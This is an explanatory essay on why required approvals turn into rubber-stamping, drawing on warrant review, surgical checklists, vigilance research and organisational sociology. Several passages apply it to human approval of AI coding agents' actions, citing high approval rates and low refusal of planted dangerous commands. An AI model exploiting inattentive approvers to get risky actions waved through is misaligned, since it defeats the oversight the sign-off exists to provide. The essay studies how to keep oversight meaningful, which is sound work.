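# How required sign-offs become ceremony, and what keeps them meaningful

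## What is a required sign-off for, and how can one tell that it has become a ceremony?

A required sign-off is an approval that a named person must give, on the record, before an action may go ahead. Surgeons, programmers, arms exporters and police officers work under such rules. Approvers often keep signing long after they have stopped looking at what they approve, which is usually called rubber-stamping. Doctors, lawyers and sociologists have studied rubber-stamping for decades. It now matters to software developers too, because one person can receive dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day from AI programs that act on their own.

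The search warrant is an old example of a required sign-off. In the United States, police who want to search a home usually have to give a judge a sworn statement (an affidavit) of their grounds. The judge signs if the statement shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. People take the signature as proof that somebody with no stake in the investigation read the grounds and found them good enough. Justice Robert Jackson of the Supreme Court wrote in 1948 that the protection comes from having "a neutral and detached magistrate" draw the inference instead of the officer investigating the case. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article on how judges in Utah review warrant applications, opens with that passage.

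The article covers 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved over 93% of them at the first attempt and over 98% in the end. The median time from opening the file to sending back a decision was three minutes, and one in ten reviews took a minute or less. The researchers compared those times with the length of the affidavits and concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the warrants they approved. How serious this is depends on what the signature is for.

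### Four purposes in one signature

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers who require a person's involvement in automated decisions rarely explain what they want the person to do. It lists nine roles the person might fill, from correcting errors to preserving a job. Sign-offs in general mostly serve four purposes.

The obvious purpose of a required sign-off is to have an approver look for faults in a request and stop it if there are any. Even a real check may do this badly. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and started taking money from their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were alike, review cut the error rate by about half but left it far too high.

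A sign-off can also exist to make someone decide. A patient signs a consent form because the choice about her body is hers, not to check the surgeon's plan for mistakes. Sometimes a sign-off is useful because it causes a delay. Regulators could slow down high-frequency trading, for instance, by requiring a human to approve each trade.

A required sign-off also assigns responsibility, so people know afterwards whom to question and perhaps whom to sue. Crootof and colleagues think this can be fair when the signer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the decision. A signer who lacks them becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they had no real means of changing.

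The last purpose, getting the requester to prepare better, takes effect before the approver signs. An officer who expects a judge to read the affidavit has a reason to gather more evidence or drop a weak case. Something similar happens at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents and terrorists. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate that the government alters many applications before final submission and withholds some, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them.

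A sign-off can fail at finding faults and still serve the other purposes. When a Utah judge only skims an affidavit, a police officer has still had to write down the grounds for a search under oath, where a defence lawyer can later attack them, and the warrant still carries the judge's name. These benefits may not last. Requesters who discover that nobody reads their requests have less reason to prepare them carefully, and a judge who answers for something unread is close to being there only to take the blame. This is an inference, which the Utah figures do not test.

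The term "ceremony" comes from sociology, where Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, used it for activity that matters because a rule calls for it, whatever its concrete effects. They argued that hospitals and schools gain legitimacy and money by keeping up the expected procedures, and protect those procedures by letting daily work diverge from them, which they called decoupling. In this sense, an approval is ceremonial if it appears on the record as required but does not depend on any examination of the request. The natural test is whether the approver would have signed a bad request just as readily.

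### Approval rate and catch rate

Critics of a sign-off nearly always begin with its approval rate, the share of requests that the approver lets through. US courts refused five of the 13,593 wiretap applications they received from 2008 to 2012, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. That approval rate of 99.96% is equally consistent with judges who sign anything and with prosecutors who never bring a weak application.

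To judge a sign-off, one would want to know its catch rate, which is the share of requests deserving refusal that the approver refuses. Two approvers can refuse the same number of requests and have very different catch rates. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them deserve refusal. Reviewer A reads them all, refuses 9 of the 10, and refuses one sound request by mistake. Reviewer B reads nothing and refuses 10 at random.

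| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests refused | 9 of 10 | 0.1 of 10 |
| Sound requests refused | 1 of 990 | 9.9 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 1% |

Each of B's refusals has a one in a hundred chance of landing on a faulty request, so in about nine batches out of ten, B's ten refusals catch no faulty requests. Anyone who saw only the approval rates would think A and B were equally strict.

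A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of requests that are faulty, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of sound requests that the approver wrongly refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

When *p* is 1%, a reviewer who catches everything has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a reviewer who catches nothing, and a small change in *f* is enough to hide that difference. The better requesters prepare, the smaller *p* becomes and the closer the approval rate gets to 100%. So a sign-off that works mainly by deterring bad requests will have nearly the same approval rate as a rubber stamp.

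The catch rate can also mislead on its own, since a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. It should be reported with the number of sound requests refused. The larger difficulty is that calculating it requires knowing which requests were faulty, and usually nobody does. The Utah researchers had no independent standard for sorting their affidavits into good and bad. They closely read a random sample of the approved ones and found some that were unconstitutionally vague and others with important errors that the judge had missed. The catch rate was therefore below 100%, but we can't tell from this whether Utah's judges are more like A or more like B.

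### What to measure instead

Four other indicators get closer to the question, and all of them can go wrong.

Time spent is the easiest sign to check, because computer systems log it anyway. Very short times are the strongest evidence, since nobody can examine a document faster than they can read it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed off in batches on refusals to pay claims that an algorithm had flagged, without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. (The doctors were approving refusals, so the patients bore the cost.) Times of about three minutes, as in Utah, are harder to interpret. Utah's clock ran from the opening of the file to the decision, so it included whatever else the judge did in between, and the review itself may have been shorter. But a quick review may also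 be adequate, since an experienced judge may know where to look and warrants for drunk-driving blood tests follow a template. Leaving out the blood-test warrants raised the median for approved warrants only from 2:50 to 3:11, so they don't explain much of the speed. Nobody has established how long a proper review takes, however, and an approver who knows about the clock can leave the file open.

Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly, because whoever inserts the faulty request knows the right answer. They can also show how little an approval rate reveals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts from the company's coding program, while paid testers refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The figures come from different groups, and the testers knew they were being evaluated and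 were not working on their own projects, which may have made them more or less careful. Planted faults also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to spot the plants and still miss the real faults. In some places, such as an operating theatre, planting a live fault would be indefensible.

One way to tell whether a sign-off has become a ceremony is to watch what people do and compare it with what they recorded. *Surgical safety checklist compliance* (Gul, Nazir and colleagues, 2022) describes a checklist with three parts: a sign-in before anaesthesia, a time-out before the first cut, and a sign-out around the time the patient leaves the theatre. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) used video of 45 gynaecological operations in a single theatre. According to the medical records, staff completed 89% of the checklist's items, but the video showed that they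 completed 47%. Compliance with the sign-in and the time-out was still 100% on the video, so most of the gap came from items the team skipped during checks they did carry out.

Sometimes the paperwork alone exposes the problem. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a 2022 study, found that the form had reached the patient's chart in 93% of cases, but only 22% were complete. Observation can miss the problem because it captures only behaviour. A nurse can read every item aloud, and a surgeon can answer every one, without either of them checking anything. People may also behave better when they know about the camera, in which case 47% is too high. The sample was also small, with 45 operations in one room.

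The remaining indicator is the number of changes made because of review. It detects approvers who send requests back or trim them but rarely refuse them. Walton reported that from July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters before the surveillance court involved substantive changes that resulted from the court's questions or actions, excluding typographical corrections. The approval rate for final applications was over 99%. In 2026 James Boasberg, another former presiding judge of the court, said that judges modify or pare back about one in five, as reported in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. These figures are decent evidence that somebody was reading the applications. But they come from the court's own judges, who were answering the charge of rubber-stamping, and Walton conceded that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone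 had caused it, "can be a judgment call". The count also gives a reworded paragraph the same weight as a dropped target. Requesters who expect a trim could ask for more than they need, which would raise the figure without protecting anyone. It is also hard to tell whether a quarter is a lot without the same statistic for ordinary warrants, which Lawfare complained that the press had not reported.

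### Five cases, and why they bear on AI agents

Five kinds of sign-off have left enough evidence to study at length, and they differ in who asks, who approves and who gets hurt.

- With the surgical checklist, the operating team asks to proceed and the same team gives the approval, while the patient bears the harm of a missed fault.
- With the consent form, a doctor or researcher asks, and the patient or volunteer who signs is also the one at risk.
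- With the cookie banner, a website's owner asks to track a visitor, who approves with a click and bears the loss of privacy.
- With compulsory code review, a programmer asks to add a change to a shared program, a colleague approves it, and the program's users suffer if it is faulty.
- With export controls, a company asks to sell a sensitive product abroad, government officials approve, and the harm may fall on people in another country whom nobody consulted.

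An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a given goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Many agents ask a person for approval before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

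Like the older arrangements, this one has a request, an approver, and often someone outside the conversation who will bear the harm, such as customers whose records are in a database that a command would delete. Supervising agents also combines difficulties that the five cases show separately. Surgical teams check their own work under time pressure. Patients approve things they may not understand, and website visitors face the same question repeatedly from a party that wants them to agree. Code reviewers read technical changes line by line, which is nearly the same job as supervising a coding agent. Export officials have expertise and the legal power to refuse, but they also face pressure from industry and other parts of government.

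Sign-offs in medicine and licensing are only partly comparable to approvals of an AI agent's actions. A developer may answer a hundred approval prompts in a morning, far more than the number of consent forms a patient signs in a lifetime. A surgeon who asks to proceed is also a colleague who could lose their licence, unlike an agent. Studies of operating theatres and licensing offices therefore support conclusions about agents only by analogy, and direct measurements of people approving agents' actions should count for more where they exist.

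## Why do people stop examining what they approve?

People stop examining what they approve partly because of how attention works. Even a conscientious approver will probably look less closely over time if they keep seeing the same kind of request and almost never find a problem. The institution may also give approvers little to gain by looking, or need the signature more than the check. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer form won't help an approver whose manager blames her for delays.

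### Repetition, rare faults and trust in machines

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. For example, people who see a warning fifty times a day start to click through it if it has never mattered. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something over a long period, and it tends to decline as time passes. Rest should restore an approver's vigilance, but a habituated approver may click just as quickly the next morning.

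In the older vigilance experiments, people watched for signals that appeared only briefly. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's scan stays on the screen until she moves on. A warrant application or a proposed command also stays available until the approver decides, so an approver who misses a fault has probably stopped looking too soon.

One cause that researchers have measured in detail is the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search images for a target in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

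Radiologists, who search for a living, show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 test mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the caseload of an urban hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed far fewer cancers. In the clinic the miss rate was as high as 30%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The separate session also differed from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

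An approver's chance of catching a fault may depend more on how often that kind of fault turns up than on how often faults turn up in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An approver could therefore have a good catch rate overall and still miss most of the faults that come up once in several years.

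People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that they inspect less of the image before answering that nothing is there, which makes them faster but less accurate. It cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked near the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. False alarms usually fall along with correct detections, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, which suggests that searchers may also want more evidence before they report a target.

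Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because several ways of making people more careful have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image the searcher had not yet looked at. In the paper's own experiments, students searched for a letter T among L-shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of them containing a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that resembled those in the added displays.

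The tendency to miss rare targets more often has limits. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign that rarity increased misses, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Some laboratory misses happen because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times press it again before they can stop. Searchers could catch these mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances but still describes the effect as very robust. With judgement calls, rarity may even have the opposite effect. When clear examples of something become scarce, people may begin to count borderline ones, which psychologists call "prevalence-induced concept change". An approver who hardly ever sees a serious fault might then start objecting to trivial ones.

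All of these people were looking at pictures, not affidavits or code, so applying the results to written requests is an inference, though a fairly natural one when a reader has to scan a long document for a rare mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. It can affect even people who read every word. The Cigna doctors who signed an algorithm's refusals fifty at a time may have trusted the algorithm, but they may just as well have had no time or no reason to open the files, and we can't tell which from their speed alone. A better test would give people the same cases with and without the machine's recommendation. If they do worse with a wrong recommendation than with none, the recommendation is misleading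 them.

### What looking is worth to the signer

An alert approver who trusts nobody may still decide not to look. Let *p* be the chance that a request contains a fault, *d* the chance that examining it would reveal the fault, *L* the signer's own loss from approving a faulty request, and *c* the cost of looking. The signer gains from examining the request only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one request in a thousand is faulty, examination finds 80% of faults, and approving a faulty request would harm the signer as much as losing 100 hours of work. Examining a request is then worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.08 hours to her, or 4.8 minutes. If the same fault would set the institution back 10,000 hours, examination is worth 8 hours to the institution. A half-hour review is therefore well worth doing from the institution's point of view, even though it takes the signer far longer than it is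 worth to her.

The numbers are invented, and many people care about more than their own losses, but the inequality still helps distinguish cases. A patient who signs a consent form bears the consequences herself, so her *L* is very large. If patients still sign without reading, a likely reason is that *d* is close to zero, because they couldn't spot a problem even if they read the form.

In the model, a rare disaster and a common nuisance deserve equal attention whenever *p* × *L* is the same, but people may not weigh them equally. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that frequency affected their search more than reward did when the two conflicted. Approvers who behave the same way will neglect rare catastrophes more than their own stakes would justify.

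Adding another approver makes the first approver's review less valuable to her. Suppose a colleague also examines every request, also finds 80% of faults, and misses different ones. The first approver's review now matters only for the fifth of faults that the colleague misses, so its value to her drops from 4.8 minutes to just under one. She would do a three-minute review if she were the only approver, but not if she believed her colleague was doing one, and if each believes this of the other, neither will examine the request.

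Game theory gives a result for two approvers who can't tell what the other will do. Each ends up examining just enough requests to leave the other indifferent between looking and signing blind. With a three-minute review, that comes to about 47% of requests each. Each approver then misses a given fault with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.47, or about 0.625, and both miss it with probability 0.39. Together they catch 61% of faults, whereas one approver working alone would have caught 80%. If a review took only thirty seconds, both would find it worth doing and together they would catch 96%. (This assumes that each signer bears the full loss. If they can split the blame, looking is worth even less to each.)

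There is little direct evidence on whether approvers rely on each other like this. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

Refusing a request also has drawbacks for the signer. The requester knows who held up the work, whereas a missed fault may surface months later, or never, in a file with several names on it. Suppose the signer loses five hours to argument and ill will each time she refuses, and wrongly refuses 1% of sound requests even when she examines them carefully. Because sound requests are so much more common than faulty ones, she will make about twelve mistaken refusals for every correct one. The value of examining a request then falls from 4.8 minutes to about 1.6. If she would lose more than about 7.4 hours per refusal, she does best to sign even when something looks wrong,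 so she has no reason to examine requests at all.

### Why an institution may prefer the ceremony

An institution that could lose 10,000 hours ought to make its approvers look. Sociologists have given several reasons why it might not.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, in which daily work drifts away from the official procedure, mainly where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but showing that a school has taught a pupil badly is much harder. Because the official rules are general and the work varies from case to case, following the rules closely can get in the way of the work. An organisation would lose legitimacy if it defied the rules or admitted that they don't fit, and decoupling lets it avoid doing either.

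Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that hand work to professionals and leave them alone, set vague goals, and avoid collecting figures on results. Daily work then depends on what they call a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Inspecting somebody's work challenges that assumption and may turn up something embarrassing, so these organisations keep their inspections but make them ceremonial. Colleagues in such a place find an approver who signs without reading easier to work with than one who insists on reading everything.

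Decoupling could also explain why so few organisations know their approvers' catch rate, since any that measured it might have to admit that the rate is low. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions with examples but did not test them.

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power of the London School of Economics describes how auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment after the early 1980s. He traces the growth to political demands for accountability, and his subtitle calls audits "rituals of verification". Auditors can't watch all the work, so they tend to check an organisation's own system of controls, and the organisation learns to produce records that an auditor can check. The audit reassures outsiders even if the auditor has learned little about the work. In a sign-off, the signature serves as that record. An auditor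 who relied on the medical records in the operating-theatre video study would have credited staff with nearly twice as many checklist items as they completed.

Lauren Edelman, who studied law and organisations, asked how courts come to accept such records as proof. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in its summary of Edelman's 1992 article. Many responded with symbolic compliance, setting up visible structures that signalled respect for the law, such as grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, whether or not these changed how managers treated people. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, argues that these structures came to stand for compliance, first within organisations and eventually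 in the courts. Edelman called this process, in which employers help decide what the law requires of them, legal endogeneity.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, analysed 989 federal court opinions on job discrimination from the first 35 years after the Act to see how judges' deference to such structures related to case outcomes. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated its existence as evidence against discrimination without asking whether it worked. With other features of the case held constant, each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, compared with about 70% for each structure a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined procedure therefore served the employer nearly as well as one a judge had examined and approved. Deference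 also became more common, rising in the trial courts from 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999.

Written opinions don't show whether deference led judges to their decisions or only helped them justify decisions they had already made. Krieger and colleagues tried to find out which by looking at 450 rulings in which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. The association was about as strong in those rulings, which suggests that judges were not mainly using the structures as a conscious excuse.

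The problem may extend well beyond employment. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec writes that environmental, securities and health care law in the United States all reduce the liability of organisations that can show they have "effective" internal compliance structures. Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct. In the model, if a court will accept a signed form as proof of care, the institution may be liable for very little when a fault does 10,000 hours' worth of harm to outsiders. It then has hardly more reason than the signer to want a real examination.

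### What a ceremony can still achieve

Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a procedure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Treating staff as competent and honest may even be the best way to get good work out of them. If so, strict inspection could do damage by signalling to careful people that nobody trusts them.

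A sign-off can also make requesters more careful, as Walton said of the government's applications to the surveillance court. The model suggests that this benefit has a limit if requesters take care only because somebody might read what they send. As they improve, *p* falls, and below a certain point the approver no longer gains from looking. Requesters eventually notice and become careless, *p* rises, and the approver has a reason to look again. The fault rate should hover around the point where *p* × *d* × *L* equals *c*, which is

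*p* = *c* / (*d* × *L*)

With a half-hour review and the earlier figures for *d* and *L*, that is 0.5 / 80, or one faulty request in 160. Making reviews quicker or raising the signer's stake would lower that rate. But some requesters have other reasons to be careful. Police officers still have to swear to their affidavits, and the committed staff whom Meyer and Rowan describe don't need to fear an approver to do careful work.

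Whether ceremony does more good than harm probably depends on whether it comes with concrete goals and accountability. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers that set such goals, and had to answer for meeting them, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, still lists the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research. An organisation could test this by dropping a sign-off that nobody reads and seeing whether the requests get worse.

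### What each cause predicts

Most of these causes produce the same quick signatures and high approval rates, and several can operate at once. They differ in where the problem should be worst and what other signs should appear.

| Cause | Examination should be weakest | Further sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Where similar requests come often | Approvers look harder when requests become fewer or change in appearance |
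| Falling vigilance | Late in a long session | Approvers recover after a break |
| Low-prevalence effect | Where faults, or faults of one kind, are rare | The catch rate rises when planted test cases make faults more common |
| Automation bias | Where a machine has made a wrong recommendation | Approvers do better on the same cases without the recommendation |
| Small personal stake | Where other people bear the loss and reviews take long | Approvers look harder when reviews get quicker or they bear more of the loss |
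| Shared responsibility | Where several people must sign | Each approver catches more when signing alone |
| Blame for delay | Near deadlines, or when the requester is powerful | Approvers notice faults and sign anyway |
| Decoupling | Where results are hard to judge | Records look complete while practice differs, and nobody measures the catch rate |
| Symbolic compliance | Where the law is vague and courts accept a procedure's existence as proof | The procedure spreads quickly without better results |

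People usually stop examining what they approve for more than one reason. A surgical team, for example, runs its checklist several times a day, rarely finds anything wrong, shares the task among several people and has a patient waiting on the table.

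## Did surgical checklists make operations safer?

Deaths fell by nearly half in the first hospitals to test the surgical safety checklist, but they hardly changed when Ontario, Canada, adopted it. Surgeons still disagree about why. The first results may have overstated the benefit, or many of Ontario's teams may have ticked the boxes without going through the list.

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team is supposed to go through aloud at three pauses.

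- **Sign-in**, before anaesthesia. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation, its site and their consent. They check that someone has marked the site and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also go over allergies, the patient's airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.
- **Time-out**, before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the site and the operation. The surgeon describes any difficult steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist raises concerns about this particular patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment. The team also checks that the patient has had any antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.
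- **Sign-out**, before the patient leaves the theatre. A nurse reads out the name of the operation, confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments, checks the specimen labels and asks about equipment problems. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then discuss what matters most for the patient's recovery.

Some of these items have a yes-or-no answer that a tick can record well enough, but others require people to tell each other something, and a tick can't show whether anyone listened.

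### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital tracked consecutive patients in the same operating rooms before and after introducing the checklist, for a total of 3,733 patients before and 3,955 after. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

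A before-and-after study can't easily separate the effect of a checklist from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this problem, and the overall result held when they removed any one hospital from the analysis. People may also work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Results were much the same after adjusting for whether a data collector was in the room, but teams without one may still have known about the study.

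It is also unclear which part of the checklist helped. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. In one of the poorer hospitals, the share given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, while wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The drop in infections is large enough to account for the hospital's whole fall in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%. In one of the richer hospitals, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7%. Better communication, chance, or closer attention during the study could explain that.

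The effect on deaths was less certain in rich countries. In the four hospitals there, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

### Ontario's 101 hospitals

Governments promoted checklists without waiting for more evidence. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used the Ontario hospitals' adoption of checklists as a natural experiment. They compared three months of operations from before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months from after, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. The sample included 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, in 101 hospitals. The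 data came from administrative health records, and the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients and the types of surgery.

Deaths within 30 days or before discharge went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. No individual hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths.

The odds of dying were 9% lower after adoption (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, in this case from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. Over 106,370 operations, that would mean anything from about 150 fewer deaths to about 20 more.

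If the two periods were otherwise comparable, this interval excludes anything like the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study. It can't exclude a smaller but still worthwhile benefit, or no benefit at all. Atul Gawande, the surgeon whose research group helped develop the checklist, complained in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that more than 200,000 operations were plenty. That was enough to detect a large effect, but Gawande was right that it was too few to reliably detect a small one. By the usual formula, a study would need about 295,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%.

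Gawande also pointed out that a fifth of the operations were on eyes, where patients almost never die. This objection is weaker, because the results were similar for Ontario's inpatients alone. Their death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the eight-hospital study, and it fell to 1.58%. That change is proportionally similar to the one for all patients and could also be due to chance.

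The interval for complications ran from 0.90 to 1.03, so they probably did not fall by much more than 10%, whereas they fell by 36% in the eight hospitals. But administrative records are a poor way to count complications and may have hidden some improvement.

Perhaps Ontario's hospitals had less to gain from the checklist. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a summary on the US government patient-safety site PSNet, notes that their rates of death and complications before the checklist were similar to the rates earlier studies had found after it. Many of the items were also old requirements. Urbach and colleagues wrote in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that North American hospitals had monitored patients' oxygen during surgery for decades, and that accreditors had long required them to mark the surgical site.

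### Did Ontario's teams perform the checklist?

Ontario's hospitals together reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The figure came from a coordinator in each theatre, often a nurse on the team, and the researchers observed no operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, thought the most likely explanation for the disappointing result was that the checklist "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Gawande compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He also thought three months was too soon to judge, since deaths in a US programme had taken about that long to start falling.

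Urbach and colleagues found it odd that hardly anyone considered that the checklist might not work. Their critics had accepted before-and-after studies when the results were good. The early results also seemed implausibly large, because halving deaths would exceed both the combined effect of the checklist's separate items and earlier estimates of how many surgical deaths were preventable. Ontario's hospitals had also made some effort to introduce the list, with 97 of the 101 using an educational programme or other special measure, although the province did not require formal team training.

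Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients whose teams didn't won't settle whether it made operations safer. In a Dutch hospital, teams fully completed it for 39% of operations, and those patients had less than half the odds of dying. But the teams tended to leave it incomplete in emergencies and for the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway.

Leape's explanation is plausible, given what observers have seen elsewhere, but if he was right, it still counts against the mandate. A government can order hospitals to adopt a checklist and report on it. Ontario's results are much better evidence of what that order achieves than of what happens when a team goes through the list properly.

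### Programmes with training, and one randomised trial

The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, combined checklists with team training. It closed operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to use checklists to guide briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Each hospital prepared for two months beforehand and received four coaching calls over the following year.

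*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) analysed 182,409 operations at 108 of these hospitals. Annual deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at the 34 still waiting for it. Each extra quarter in the programme was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

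Comparing trained hospitals with those still waiting is a stronger design than a plain before-and-after comparison, because surgery may have been getting safer everywhere. But the order was not random. Planners considered which hospitals were ready, and readier hospitals may have been improving already. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups finished at 14. Some of the difference could therefore be hospitals returning to normal after a bad year, although the researchers still found a larger fall in the trained group after matching hospitals on their starting rates and other characteristics. The study also cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training and coaching that came with it.

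Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, every group of surgical teams eventually adopts the checklist, but the groups switch at different times and in random order. Researchers can then compare groups that have switched with groups that haven't during the same period, which should keep them from mistaking a general improvement in surgery for an effect of the checklist. Complications fell by 42%. Gawande publicised that figure, and a surgeon blogging as Skeptical Scalpel quoted it in *Do surgical checklists work?* (2014). Skeptical Scalpel had introduced a checklist as a chairman of surgery but doubted that the trial settled the question.

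The trial showed no statistically significant fall in deaths. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate in the medical journal BMJ, David Urbach and Justin Dimick called it the only published randomised study of checklists and repeated two criticisms of it. The trial was not blinded, which matters because deciding what counts as a complication can involve judgement. The researchers also left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not followed the list. If those patients were sicker than average, as in the Dutch hospital, leaving them out would exaggerate the benefit.

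Alex Haynes and Gawande defended the checklist, partly with evidence from Scotland and South Carolina. Surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no similar change among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training. They did not fall in the state's other hospitals, and Urbach and Dimick replied that there was no effect on deaths statewide. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. Haynes and Gawande accepted that teams able to improve benefit most from a checklist, but argued that even those teams need a tool to work with.

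These results are all consistent with a modest benefit that is larger where hospitals also train their teams. The evidence that checklists reduce complications is stronger than the evidence that they reduce deaths.

### What staff recorded and what cameras captured

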